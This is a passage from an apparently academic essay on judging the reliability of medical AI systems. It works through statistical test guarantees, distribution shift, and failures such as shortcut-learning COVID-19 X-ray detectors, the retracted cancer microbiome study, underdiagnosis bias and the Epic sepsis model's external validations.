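Monitoring matters because developers can change software after a regulator approves it, whereas aspirin remains the same molecule. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, warn that a system that keeps learning could treat groups of patients fairly during testing and develop a bias later. Developers can prevent this by freezing the model. IDx-DR is "locked" in this way, though McCradden and colleagues found no published record of continuing safety checks. A frozen model can still perform worse when its surroundings change, but so can a drug, such as an antibiotic to which bacteria evolve resistance.

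A model's effect also depends heavily on local equipment and routines. Google Health installed a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in eleven clinics in Thailand. The system accepted only high-quality images, but staff took many of the photographs in poor light. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, and those patients had to come back another day. McCradden and colleagues mention SepsisWatch, a real sepsis system whose success depended on nurses urging their colleagues to respond to it. A drug's effect depends on circumstances too, since patients forget to take their pills, but two hospitals' patients are probably more alike in their biology than the hospitals are in their cameras, records and routines.

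Genin and Grote support randomised trials of medical AI but think researchers can't simply copy the design of drug trials. A drug acts on the patient, while a diagnostic model produces a diagnosis that the doctor may ignore. A trial therefore tests the doctors and the model together, and most of the early trials had only four to eight doctors. If the more experienced doctors happen to get the model, their patients will probably do better even if the model doesn't help. Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to doctors first and then decide at random, for each patient, whether the doctor gets the model's output, so that every doctor works both with and without it.

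It is also hard to keep doctors from knowing whether a computer is helping them. Wang and colleagues tried to in a trial of a system that marks polyps, small growths in the bowel, during a colonoscopy. For the comparison group, they built a sham system that marked things like bubbles and faeces. In both groups, a senior doctor watched the marks on a separate screen and pointed them out with a laser to the doctor performing the examination. Genin and Grote object that the sham system distracted doctors in the comparison group, which would make the real system look better than it is. They suggest that a human expert in another room could make the marks for the comparison group, although the trial would then show only whether the system is better than human help. They also want longer trials, because doctors may concentrate harder while the system is new.

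Even a perfect trial wouldn't quite answer the reliabilist's question, because it would test whether patients do better when doctors use the model, not whether the model's outputs are true. Doctors using a system that correctly finds every tiny polyp may treat growths that would never have caused harm. Alerts that were no better than chance, on the other hand, might still help patients if they made doctors look more carefully. Ratti and Zuchowski ask for "adequate" outputs, which could mean either outputs that are true or outputs that help patients.

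### What theory does for drugs

The most important difference for use-reliability is the role of theory. Supporters of evidence-based medicine tend to give little weight to evidence about how a drug works, though Ratti and Zuchowski acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars want to count it alongside trials. Kimmelman and London are closer to those scholars, since they hold that theories of disease and drug action inform every decision in drug development. They add that doctors need these theories to treat patients who differ from those in the trials, which doctors often do. One paper, by Kimmelman and London, gives an estimate that half of all cancer drugs are used off-label, while another, by London and Kimmelman, puts the figure at about a third of cancer prescriptions.

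Medicine relies least on theory when a trial shows that a drug works for the kind of people in the trial. That is close to what ensemble-reliability requires, so the analogy seems strong there, but it is weaker for use-reliability. Doctors can judge whether a drug is safe for someone with failing kidneys by asking how the body gets rid of it. They usually have no comparable theory of what the sepsis model responds to that would help them judge whether it will work with a new blood analyser. For the same reason, the people who write the learning ensemble may not know which conditions to list.

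Genin and Grote recommend looking for a different kind of mechanism, namely how the system changed doctors' decisions. Knowing this could help a hospital judge whether a system will suit its routines, but it wouldn't show whether the model performs well with the new analyser.

Theory can also mislead drug developers. The cancer drug sunitinib blocks enzymes that help tumours grow a blood supply, and another drug that interferes with the blood supply had worked against colorectal cancer. Developers therefore pursued sunitinib for colorectal cancer, although patients with that disease hadn't responded in the first trials. They never got it to work. London could reasonably reply that the hospital should ignore theory and test the model with the new analyser. That is good advice, but a hospital that has to retest the system after every change gets little use from the old evidence, and a learning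 ensemble was partly meant to let the hospital apply that evidence to the changed system.

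## Ensemble-reliability, or whether the system works where it was built

Even if the hospital keeps its old blood analyser and uses the sepsis model only on the ward the developers built it for, the model could still be wrong too often to be worth consulting. A system is ensemble-reliable if it is disposed to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context. Ratti and Zuchowski also use "ensemble-reliability" for the practice of assembling an ensemble, but from here on it means only the finished system's disposition, since that is what a doctor relies on.

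"Original context" could mean either the data from which the developers drew their training and test cases or the setting in which they meant people to use the system. The two are nearly the same if a hospital ward trained a model on last year's patients and uses it on similar patients now. But a model can do very well on its own data and be useless in the intended setting. Ratti and Zuchowski classify several such models as failures of ensemble-reliability, so they seem to mean the setting rather than the data.

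### What a held-out test proves

The most precise evidence comes from testing the model on cases that the developers held back from training. To find the margin of error δ that holds with 95% confidence for N test cases, we can set the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, 2·exp(−2Nδ²), equal to 0.05 and solve for δ:

δ = √(ln 40 / 2N) ≈ 1.36 / √N

With 1,000 test cases the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 1.4. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula holds for any model, however opaque, but it is conservative. For a model that gets 90% of 10,000 cases right, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 points rather than 1.4.

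The cases have to be independent, so ten X-rays of one patient count for less than X-rays of ten patients. They also have to come from the same source as the cases the model will be used on. Grote and colleagues add that the guarantee applies only before anyone draws the sample. Developers who happen to draw an unrepresentative sample get no warning.

A test can't detect a flaw that the test cases share with the training cases. If a hospital's records wrongly list many sepsis patients as free of sepsis, the model is scored as correct when it repeats the mistake. Adding 100,000 more cases from the same records would only give a more precise estimate of how well the model agrees with the records.

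### Positive and negative mechanisms

The other components of a learning ensemble provide evidence that the test does not. Ratti and Zuchowski think a component can do this through a positive mechanism, by giving reason to expect adequate outputs. For example, if developers trained the sepsis model on patients from six hospitals, it has probably learned something about sepsis rather than about the practices of one hospital. A component can also work through a negative mechanism, by showing that the developers avoided a known failure. They might have checked that no patient appears in both the training and test sets.

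A negative mechanism shows only that a system is more reliable than it would be with the failure, not that it is reliable. Suppose that 30% of models of some kind have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, and that a check detects 80% of those models with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of having the shortcut (0.06 / 0.76). It could also have some other shortcut that the check doesn't test for.

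Ratti and Zuchowski list 14 components in their summary, 12 of which bear on ensemble-reliability. Seven of those 12 give only negative support, so much of the support for ensemble-reliability depends on ruling out failures that people have already noticed.

### Boundaries, performance and function

The boundaries dimension covers who can use the system, what it runs on and what data went into it. SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for planning clinical trials of AI, warns that unclear instructions can make it hard to tell whether an error came from the user or the system. Ratti and Zuchowski list the users' expertise only as support for use-reliability, but it seems to matter in the original setting too, since the night staff on the sepsis ward may never have met the people who tested the software.

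Hardware matters because it can slow down or partly fail without anyone noticing. A sepsis model on a failing server might display a label based on measurements from hours earlier. Developers should also document where they got the data, why they chose it, how well it represents the patients and what minimum quality they required.

In the performance dimension, a badly chosen score can hide errors. Suppose a program searches 10,000 entries in patients' records for the 20 that mention a drug allergy. It returns 40 entries, of which 18 are right. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99.8%, but its precision is only 45%, so more than half of what it returns is wrong. Specificity is high despite these errors because nearly all the entries were easy to rule out. Ratti and Zuchowski cite earlier work by Ratti and Graves, who suggest sensitivity and specificity for diagnosis, but precision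 and recall (another name for sensitivity) for searching records.

Developers should also report a confidence level for each output. These levels help only if they match the results, so that about 80% of the labels given 80% confidence are right. Developers should also give separate scores for subgroups of patients and explain how they traded missed cases against false alarms.

The functional dimension rests on a distinction from the philosophy of technology. An artefact's effect function is what it directly does, and its purpose function is the real-world aim that effect should serve. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, and its purpose function may be to hang a painting. The sepsis model classifies patients, and its purpose might be to get antibiotics to the right people sooner. It could classify perfectly and still not serve that purpose if it flagged patients only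 after the nurses had started treatment.

The purpose also affects how good the scores have to be. A label that overrides everyone else's judgement should meet a stricter standard than one a doctor treats as a second opinion.

Sometimes a system's purpose conflicts with what experts know, as with the classifier of "criminal" faces. In other cases the purpose is sensible but the output doesn't suit the setting. Ratti and Zuchowski cite Mussgnug, who noticed that developers who treat measuring poverty as a prediction task make assumptions about what counts as a good measure, and these may not work for the people who use the result.

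### COVID-19 detectors that read the markings

In the first months of the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out what they responded to. They drew on two datasets:

| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
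|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I imitated the data behind the published detectors. Dataset II looked safer, because both kinds of image came from one region.

The networks that learned from Dataset I did very well on held-back images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own data and poorly on Dataset I. Simpler models had the same problem. To check whether the two datasets defined a positive case differently, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, but the gap remained.

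DeGrave and colleagues then mapped the pixels that most influenced each output. The maps often highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the odds that the network gave for the disease rose by a factor of about a million for the image without COVID-19 and fell by a factor of about 280 for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold.

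The networks may have detected some real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the performance.

As with the photos of "criminal" faces, no source in Dataset I supplied both kinds of image, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. The held-back images had the same flaw, so the high test score was probably an accurate estimate of how well the system did on that mixture of images, but no hospital's patients would produce such a mixture.

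Ratti and Zuchowski say that more diverse sources and a clearer description of the data could have made such shortcuts less likely. Diversity alone wouldn't have been enough, since the COVID-19 images in Dataset I already came from many places. Getting both kinds of image from each source would have helped more. Anyone could have noticed the problem beforehand from a note of where each kind of image came from. An earlier study had also found that networks could detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays. But the origin of the images in these public collections was known, and researchers kept training detectors on them. So a component of this kind helps only if somebody is prepared to reject a system because of it.

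### Microbes that were not in the tumours

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) that traces of microbes could reveal what type of cancer a patient had. They took genetic sequences from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour and blood samples, and kept those that had not matched the human genome. They looked these up in a database of microbes and trained classifiers on the counts of each microbe. The classifiers could tell each of 32 cancer types from the others, mostly with 95% to 100% accuracy. The study helped launch a company, Micronoma.

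Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found two errors and judged that either was enough to invalidate the conclusions. One was that many of the supposedly non-human sequences were human. Matching sequences to the human genome typically misses some human sequences. The microbe database also included unfinished bacterial genomes, thousands of which contain human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The missed sequences from the tumours matched this DNA and were counted as bacterial. In one bladder tumour, Poore and colleagues had counted 327,985 sequences from *Streptococcus*, while Gihawi and colleagues found only one.

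The other error arose when Poore and colleagues normalised the counts, adjusting them to remove differences between batches of samples. This gave some cancer types distinctive values that had nothing to do with microbes. For example, none of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, contained any trace of the virus *Hepandensovirus*. After normalisation, 71 of them had exactly the same value for it, 3.078874655, and very few samples of other cancers had a value that low, so the classifier could recognise the cancer by that number.

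Gihawi and colleagues showed how much this mattered. They picked out 12,803 tumour samples and 66 kinds of microbe for which every original count was zero, so the counts could not distinguish one cancer from another. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original code. The resulting classifier had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and did at least as well as the published one for 14 of the 32 cancer types. Testing on held-back samples could not have exposed the error, because normalisation had given those samples the same values that marked each cancer type.

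Ratti and Zuchowski attribute the failure partly to missing information about the data. Tumour DNA is heavily mutated, so a sequence that doesn't match the standard human genome may still be human, and the contamination of genome databases was well known. But Poore and colleagues had taken contamination seriously, and their strictest procedure discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data. They had also corrected for differences between batches, which introduced the second error. A learning ensemble that listed these precautions would have looked unusually good.

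The problems were easier to spot on the functional dimension. Steven Salzberg, who led the reanalysis, pointed out in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) that the most important microbe for identifying adrenocortical carcinoma was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. Other classifiers relied on microbes known only from extreme environments. These oddities prompted the closer look, although Gihawi and colleagues didn't consider them fatal in themselves. An expert on microbes could have raised the same doubt before publication.

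Poore's group defended the work in February 2024, in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. *Nature* retracted the original paper that June with the agreement of all its authors. By then other papers had cited it 610 times. Rob Knight, its corresponding author, said that the retraction was warranted but that the paper's major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

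The later evidence mostly goes against Knight. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, extended the reanalysis to 5,734 samples and 25 cancer types. Half of the earlier counts were at least 56 times too high, and they found no evidence of a community of microbes in any of the cancers. Their method could find microbes that were present, since it detected large amounts of human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025), in *Retraction Note*, withdrew a follow-up study because they couldn't reproduce its results after the original data had been retracted.

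Austin and Korem defended the normalisation step, arguing that such adjustments can reasonably give different values to different diseases even when most of the counts are zero. In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) accepted their theoretical points but said they had misdescribed the criticism. One of the microbes Austin and Korem thought might be linked to kidney cancer is known only from a Siberian soda lake, and Salzberg challenged them to replicate the link.

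Tumours may still contain microbes. In April 2026, *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* judged many of the reported links in the same collection unreliable. But it also reported that the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory.

### Ill patients labelled healthy

The COVID-19 and microbiome classifiers used features that had little or nothing to do with disease. A network can also work reasonably well on average but fail particular groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three large public collections containing a total of 707,626 chest X-rays. A group's underdiagnosis rate is the share of its ill patients whose X-rays the network labels "no finding" instead of labelling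 them with a disease.

In the one collection that recorded ethnicity and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The network's average AUC of 0.834 on this collection does not show these differences.

The groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of a bias towards calling these patients healthy, since a network that was simply less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. Part of the pattern may come from differences in how common illness is. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients:

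| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 600 |
| Ill but labelled "no finding" | 30 | 60 |
| Healthy and labelled "no finding" | 855 | 320 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 30% | 10% |
| Share of "no finding" labels that are wrong | 3% | 16% |

The network misses a much larger share of ill patients in the younger group, but its "no finding" label is right more often for that group because few younger patients are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in the real data, where the label was correct more often for women and younger people.

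This is awkward for a simple reliabilist. If a doctor believes every "no finding" label, a larger share of the resulting beliefs will be true for younger patients than for older ones. The doctor may be well justified in believing any one of the younger patients' labels, even though the system is poor at finding young people who need treatment. The relevant score depends on the purpose function. In triage, where the label is used to decide who waits, the underdiagnosis rate matters a great deal.

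Reporting scores by subgroup would have caught this problem beforehand, if the data recorded the subgroups and included enough cases of each. Two of the three collections recorded only sex and age. In one of these two, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), men and patients over 80 instead had the highest underdiagnosis rates. But the rate for patients over 80 came from only 37 images. With 37 independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so that result could easily be due to chance.

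A network's score on a subgroup can be misleading if the labels are biased, even when the subgroup is large. In these collections, software extracted the labels from doctors' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The doctors may also have missed more illness in some groups than in others, in which case a network that repeated their mistakes would score well.

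The problem persists in newer models. In March 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model trained on images and text together and found that its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

The oldest of the four failures dates from the mid-1990s, when a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature.

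The researchers were also testing a system that learned readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because there might be similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

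The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with the latter two conditions had also received earlier or more intensive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the 1990s network had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too. Nobody had known at the time, because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

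Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the effect function could not serve the purpose function. The system predicted who would die given the usual care, but triage requires an estimate of who would die without it. No ordinary test would have shown the difference, because the test patients had also received the usual care.

They argue that documenting this fact about the data would have been enough to expose the problem, without a more readable model. This is partly right, because anyone who had written "all outcomes are for treated patients" next to "purpose: to decide whom to treat" should have become suspicious. But the suspicion would have applied to every patient and every feature, without singling out asthma or showing how to repair the model. The people running the project needed the readable rule to find a specific error.

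### Checks that don't depend on hindsight

Ratti and Zuchowski chose their examples after other people had worked out what went wrong, so each unsurprisingly fits a component. Someone assessing a new system doesn't know which component will matter. They can read that the developers normalised the data, as Poore and colleagues did, and have no reason to object.

Assessors can remove the real signal and check whether the system still works, which can reveal a problem before anyone knows what it is. Gihawi and colleagues did this with the samples that contained no microbes. An assessor of a COVID-19 detector could black out the lungs in every image, then retrain and retest the network. If the network still separates the patients well, it must be using something other than the lungs.

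Assigning labels at random, as Wu and Zhang did with their photos of faces, can't reveal a shortcut in the images, but it could have exposed the microbiome error. Gihawi and colleagues suspect that the normalisation step used information about the cancer types. If so, shuffling the cancer types before that step would have produced classifiers that accurately "predicted" the shuffled labels.

Researchers have also begun to check data before they train models on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the COVID-19 images from the others. Both did in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced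 software that automatically checks large collections of X-rays and suggests images for people to review. The paper warns that adding data doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts.

These checks would not have helped with the pneumonia networks, because the link between asthma and survival was real and the data recorded it correctly. Somebody had to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma and how they planned to use the predictions to see the danger.

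## Use-reliability, or whether the system will work somewhere new

Suppose a second hospital wants to use the sepsis model. Its patients are older, its nurses take blood less often, and its laboratory has a different analyser. A system is use-reliable if it is disposed to give adequate outputs consistently in a new context like this one. The same system can be use-reliable for one new hospital and not for another, so a claim of use-reliability needs to specify the setting.

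Ratti and Zuchowski think a good learning ensemble gives the second hospital an argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. The system gives adequate outputs as long as certain conditions stay within certain boundaries.
2. At the second hospital, those conditions stay within those boundaries.
3. So the system will probably give adequate outputs there.

A test at the first hospital rarely shows that the system works everywhere inside its boundaries. Suppose the model is correct for 95% of patients on surgical wards and 70% of patients on cancer wards. If 90% of the test patients were on surgical wards and the rest were on cancer wards, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. A cancer hospital that bought the model would get only 70% accuracy, even though the stated boundaries include cancer patients. Separate scores for each group would reveal this, but developers can't report a score for every combination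 of conditions, because ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 combinations.

It can also be hard to say whether a hospital is inside the boundaries, because only part of it may be. Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, has a sepsis model that scores each patient every 15 minutes. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan had already met the criteria for sepsis by then, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The model had no usable score for those patients before their sepsis began.

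Even if the system works everywhere within its boundaries and the second hospital is inside them, we can conclude that it will work there only if the list of conditions includes everything that affects the outputs. If nobody thought to list the analyser, the second hospital could meet every listed condition and still get bad labels.

Seven of the components that Ratti and Zuchowski list concern use-reliability, and four of these only rule out known failures. For example, developers should say how they traded missed cases against false alarms, because a hospital with few nurses on duty may not cope with the false alarms from a model tuned to catch nearly every case. Ratti and Zuchowski add that using a system for a new purpose can matter as much as using it in a new place.

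### How a new setting can differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on. When there is a shift, the guarantees from a held-out test no longer apply. To distinguish several kinds of shift, let X again stand for a patient's measurements and Y for whether the patient develops sepsis.

Sometimes only the mix of patients changes. The second hospital may have more patients over 80, which changes the distribution of measurements, P(X), but not the probability of sepsis given those measurements, P(Y | X). The model may still do badly because it saw few patients over 80 in training.

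In other cases P(Y | X) changes. A model that had learned to recognise COVID-19 from early symptoms would have become less accurate as the virus mutated and those symptoms became less typical. A new blood analyser can have the same effect without any change in the patients. If it reads 10% higher than the old one, the same reading now indicates a different state of health.

A model can also cause a shift, which researchers call performativity. If doctors give antibiotics to everyone the model flags, some of those patients will never develop sepsis, and in later data the model's warnings about them will look wrong. If developers retrain the model on that data, it may learn to rate such patients as low-risk, much as the pneumonia networks did with asthma patients.

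Grote and colleagues treat shortcuts as a separate threat, but a shortcut often does no visible harm until a shift exposes it, as happened with the COVID-19 detectors. An attacker can make the model fail without any change in the patients, by altering an image in ways that people can't see.

A change in how common an illness is has effects that are easy to calculate. Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% at two hospitals, but 20% of patients are ill at one and 2% at the other. For 1,000 patients at each, the results would be:

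| | 20% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Ill but not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 720 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 69% | 16% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are healthy | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The model is equally accurate at both hospitals, but a doctor who believes that a flagged patient is ill will usually be right at the first and usually wrong at the second. So a process reliabilist may have to say that the same model justifies this belief at the first hospital but not at the second.

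If a hospital knows the share p of its patients who are ill, it can calculate the share of flags that will be correct before it installs the system: 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). This assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same at the new hospital, but they often differ. For instance, a hospital with fewer ill patients also sees milder cases, which are harder to detect.

### When to suspend a verdict and when to revoke it

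Some changes are temporary. Durán imagines a face-recognition algorithm that measures the distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. It meets industry standards, uses a well-kept database of passport photos and works well. Then a pandemic begins, and the algorithm starts to misidentify some people wearing surgical masks.

Durán calls the evidence for such an algorithm a conditionally reliable indicator. It supports reliability in a new context only if the methods and standards behind it, and the range of cases it covers, are reliable there too. This test is nearly circular, because a border agency that asks whether the algorithm will work on masked travellers is asking whether the method is reliable in that context. The idea is more useful as a reminder to include the condition "no face coverings" in any verdict that the algorithm is reliable.

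Durán says the agency should then suspend its verdict, rather than revoke it, until the masks come off or developers switch to a method that can handle them. Elsewhere in the same discussion, though, he says "revoke" for the same case. He compares the algorithm with eyesight, which is reliable for recognising a barn on a clear day but not in fog, and people don't conclude from the fog that their eyes are bad. But if the change lasts, he thinks the algorithm no longer counts as reliable, and people should consider whether they were relying on the wrong indicators.

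That last step seems unjustified. If everybody wore masks for ever, the algorithm would still recognise uncovered faces, though this would be no use at the border. It seems better to revoke a verdict only when new evidence shows that it was wrong about the original conditions, as happened with the COVID-19 detectors. The distinction matters in practice because developers need new evidence after a revocation, but after a suspension they can rely on the old evidence once the old conditions return, perhaps with a quick check that nothing else has changed.

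A mask is easy to see, but if the laboratory changed its analyser without telling the doctors, nobody would know there was anything to suspend.

### Watson for Oncology abroad

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train it, and hospitals in several Asian countries later compared its advice with their own doctors' decisions. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies with 2,463 patients, and counted Watson as agreeing with the doctors if it had marked their choice either "recommended" or "for consideration".

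Agreement with the system's advice in other countries depended on the type of cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports agreement on lung cancer of 96% in India, 91% in Thailand and 97% in China. For breast cancer, the figures were 93%, 76% and 79%. In a later Thai study, agreement on past cases of cervical cancer was only 56%. Regional guidelines often explained the disagreements in Thailand, while in China the main reason was cost.

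Overall averages hide large differences here. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* includes a Chinese study of breast cancer in which overall agreement was 69%, but only 25% of the doctors' choices were treatments Watson "recommended". In another study, Watson and the doctors agreed on 99.6% of hormone treatments after surgery but only 7% of those for advanced disease.

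None of these figures measures how often Watson was right. High agreement on lung cancer might only mean that doctors in New York and Beijing make the same choices, good or bad. And where a Chinese doctor chose a cheaper drug, Watson's choice may have been medically better but useless to a patient who couldn't pay for it. In such a case the effect function is intact, because the system still ranks treatments as it did in New York, but ranking them that way no longer serves the purpose function. More data about tumours wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it came from drug prices.

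### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

With sepsis, researchers can at least check the predictions against what happened to the patients. They call this external validation when the patients come from outside the developers' own setting.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation with much worse results, which *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were wrong. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 145,885 visits to two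 county emergency departments, where it caught 15% of the sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning that nearly all the variation between sites came from real differences rather than chance. The average therefore poorly predicts how well the system will work at any particular hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, which range from slightly worse than a coin toss to fairly good.

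Wong and colleagues suggest that the trouble arose partly because the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on such orders may look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

Epic brought out a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients. To compare the sites, they set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

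| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But a hospital still couldn't copy another's settings. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

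The results also show the prevalence effect. MetroHealth, which runs a large Cleveland hospital that treats many poorer patients, had the best AUC and specificity, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right instead of a fifth.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, which is probably more common at Emory and MetroHealth. They can't say how well the model would have performed without the tuning. If a system includes its trained model and its data, then tuning arguably turned one system into four, and each hospital tested something slightly different from what Epic had tested.

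### Judging whether two settings are alike

The second hospital wants to know in advance whether it is more like Michigan or MetroHealth. Any two hospitals differ in many ways, most of which don't matter. To pick out the differences that do, the second hospital seems to need to know what makes the model succeed or fail there. But if it knew that, it would hardly need evidence from elsewhere. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

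Theory often helps predict whether a drug will work somewhere new. Grote and colleagues say that with machine learning, people often know too little about causes in the field to tell whether a statistical relationship will make a model more or less robust. Researchers have techniques for predicting shifts, but they have proved only that these work under simplified conditions.

This reasoning is only partly circular. A hospital can compare its patients' measurements with those in the training data before anyone knows who will develop sepsis, which would reveal a change in P(X). It can also estimate from its own records how common sepsis is. A change in P(Y | X) is harder to detect because the hospital has to wait for the outcomes. Reliabilists and defenders of transparency also disagree about whether anyone can judge similarity without knowing which features the model uses.

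The most convincing answer is to test the system at the new hospital. Evidence from elsewhere still helps the hospital choose which of several models to test, and a hospital with good reason to expect success can reasonably run a smaller test. But the more thorough the local test, the more the evidence for use-reliability resembles ordinary evidence for ensemble-reliability, gathered in a second place. The argument from boundaries matters most before the hospital has its own results.

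### Local tests and silent trials

Local tests can be slow. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 5,000 patients to see 100 cases. If the model catches 80 of those, the margin of error on its sensitivity is still about eight percentage points.

It is best to run the test silently, so that the model scores current patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. The model then can't change the outcomes it is supposed to predict, which is a particular worry with sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a test that looks for microbes in a sample of body fluid. An alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction correct. Their alerts were live, so they accept that this may have made the model look better than it was, although sepsis was no more common than before.

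They wanted to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A hospital that wants a silent trial should therefore hold it before its staff start to rely on the system.

### Monitoring and the Utah pilot

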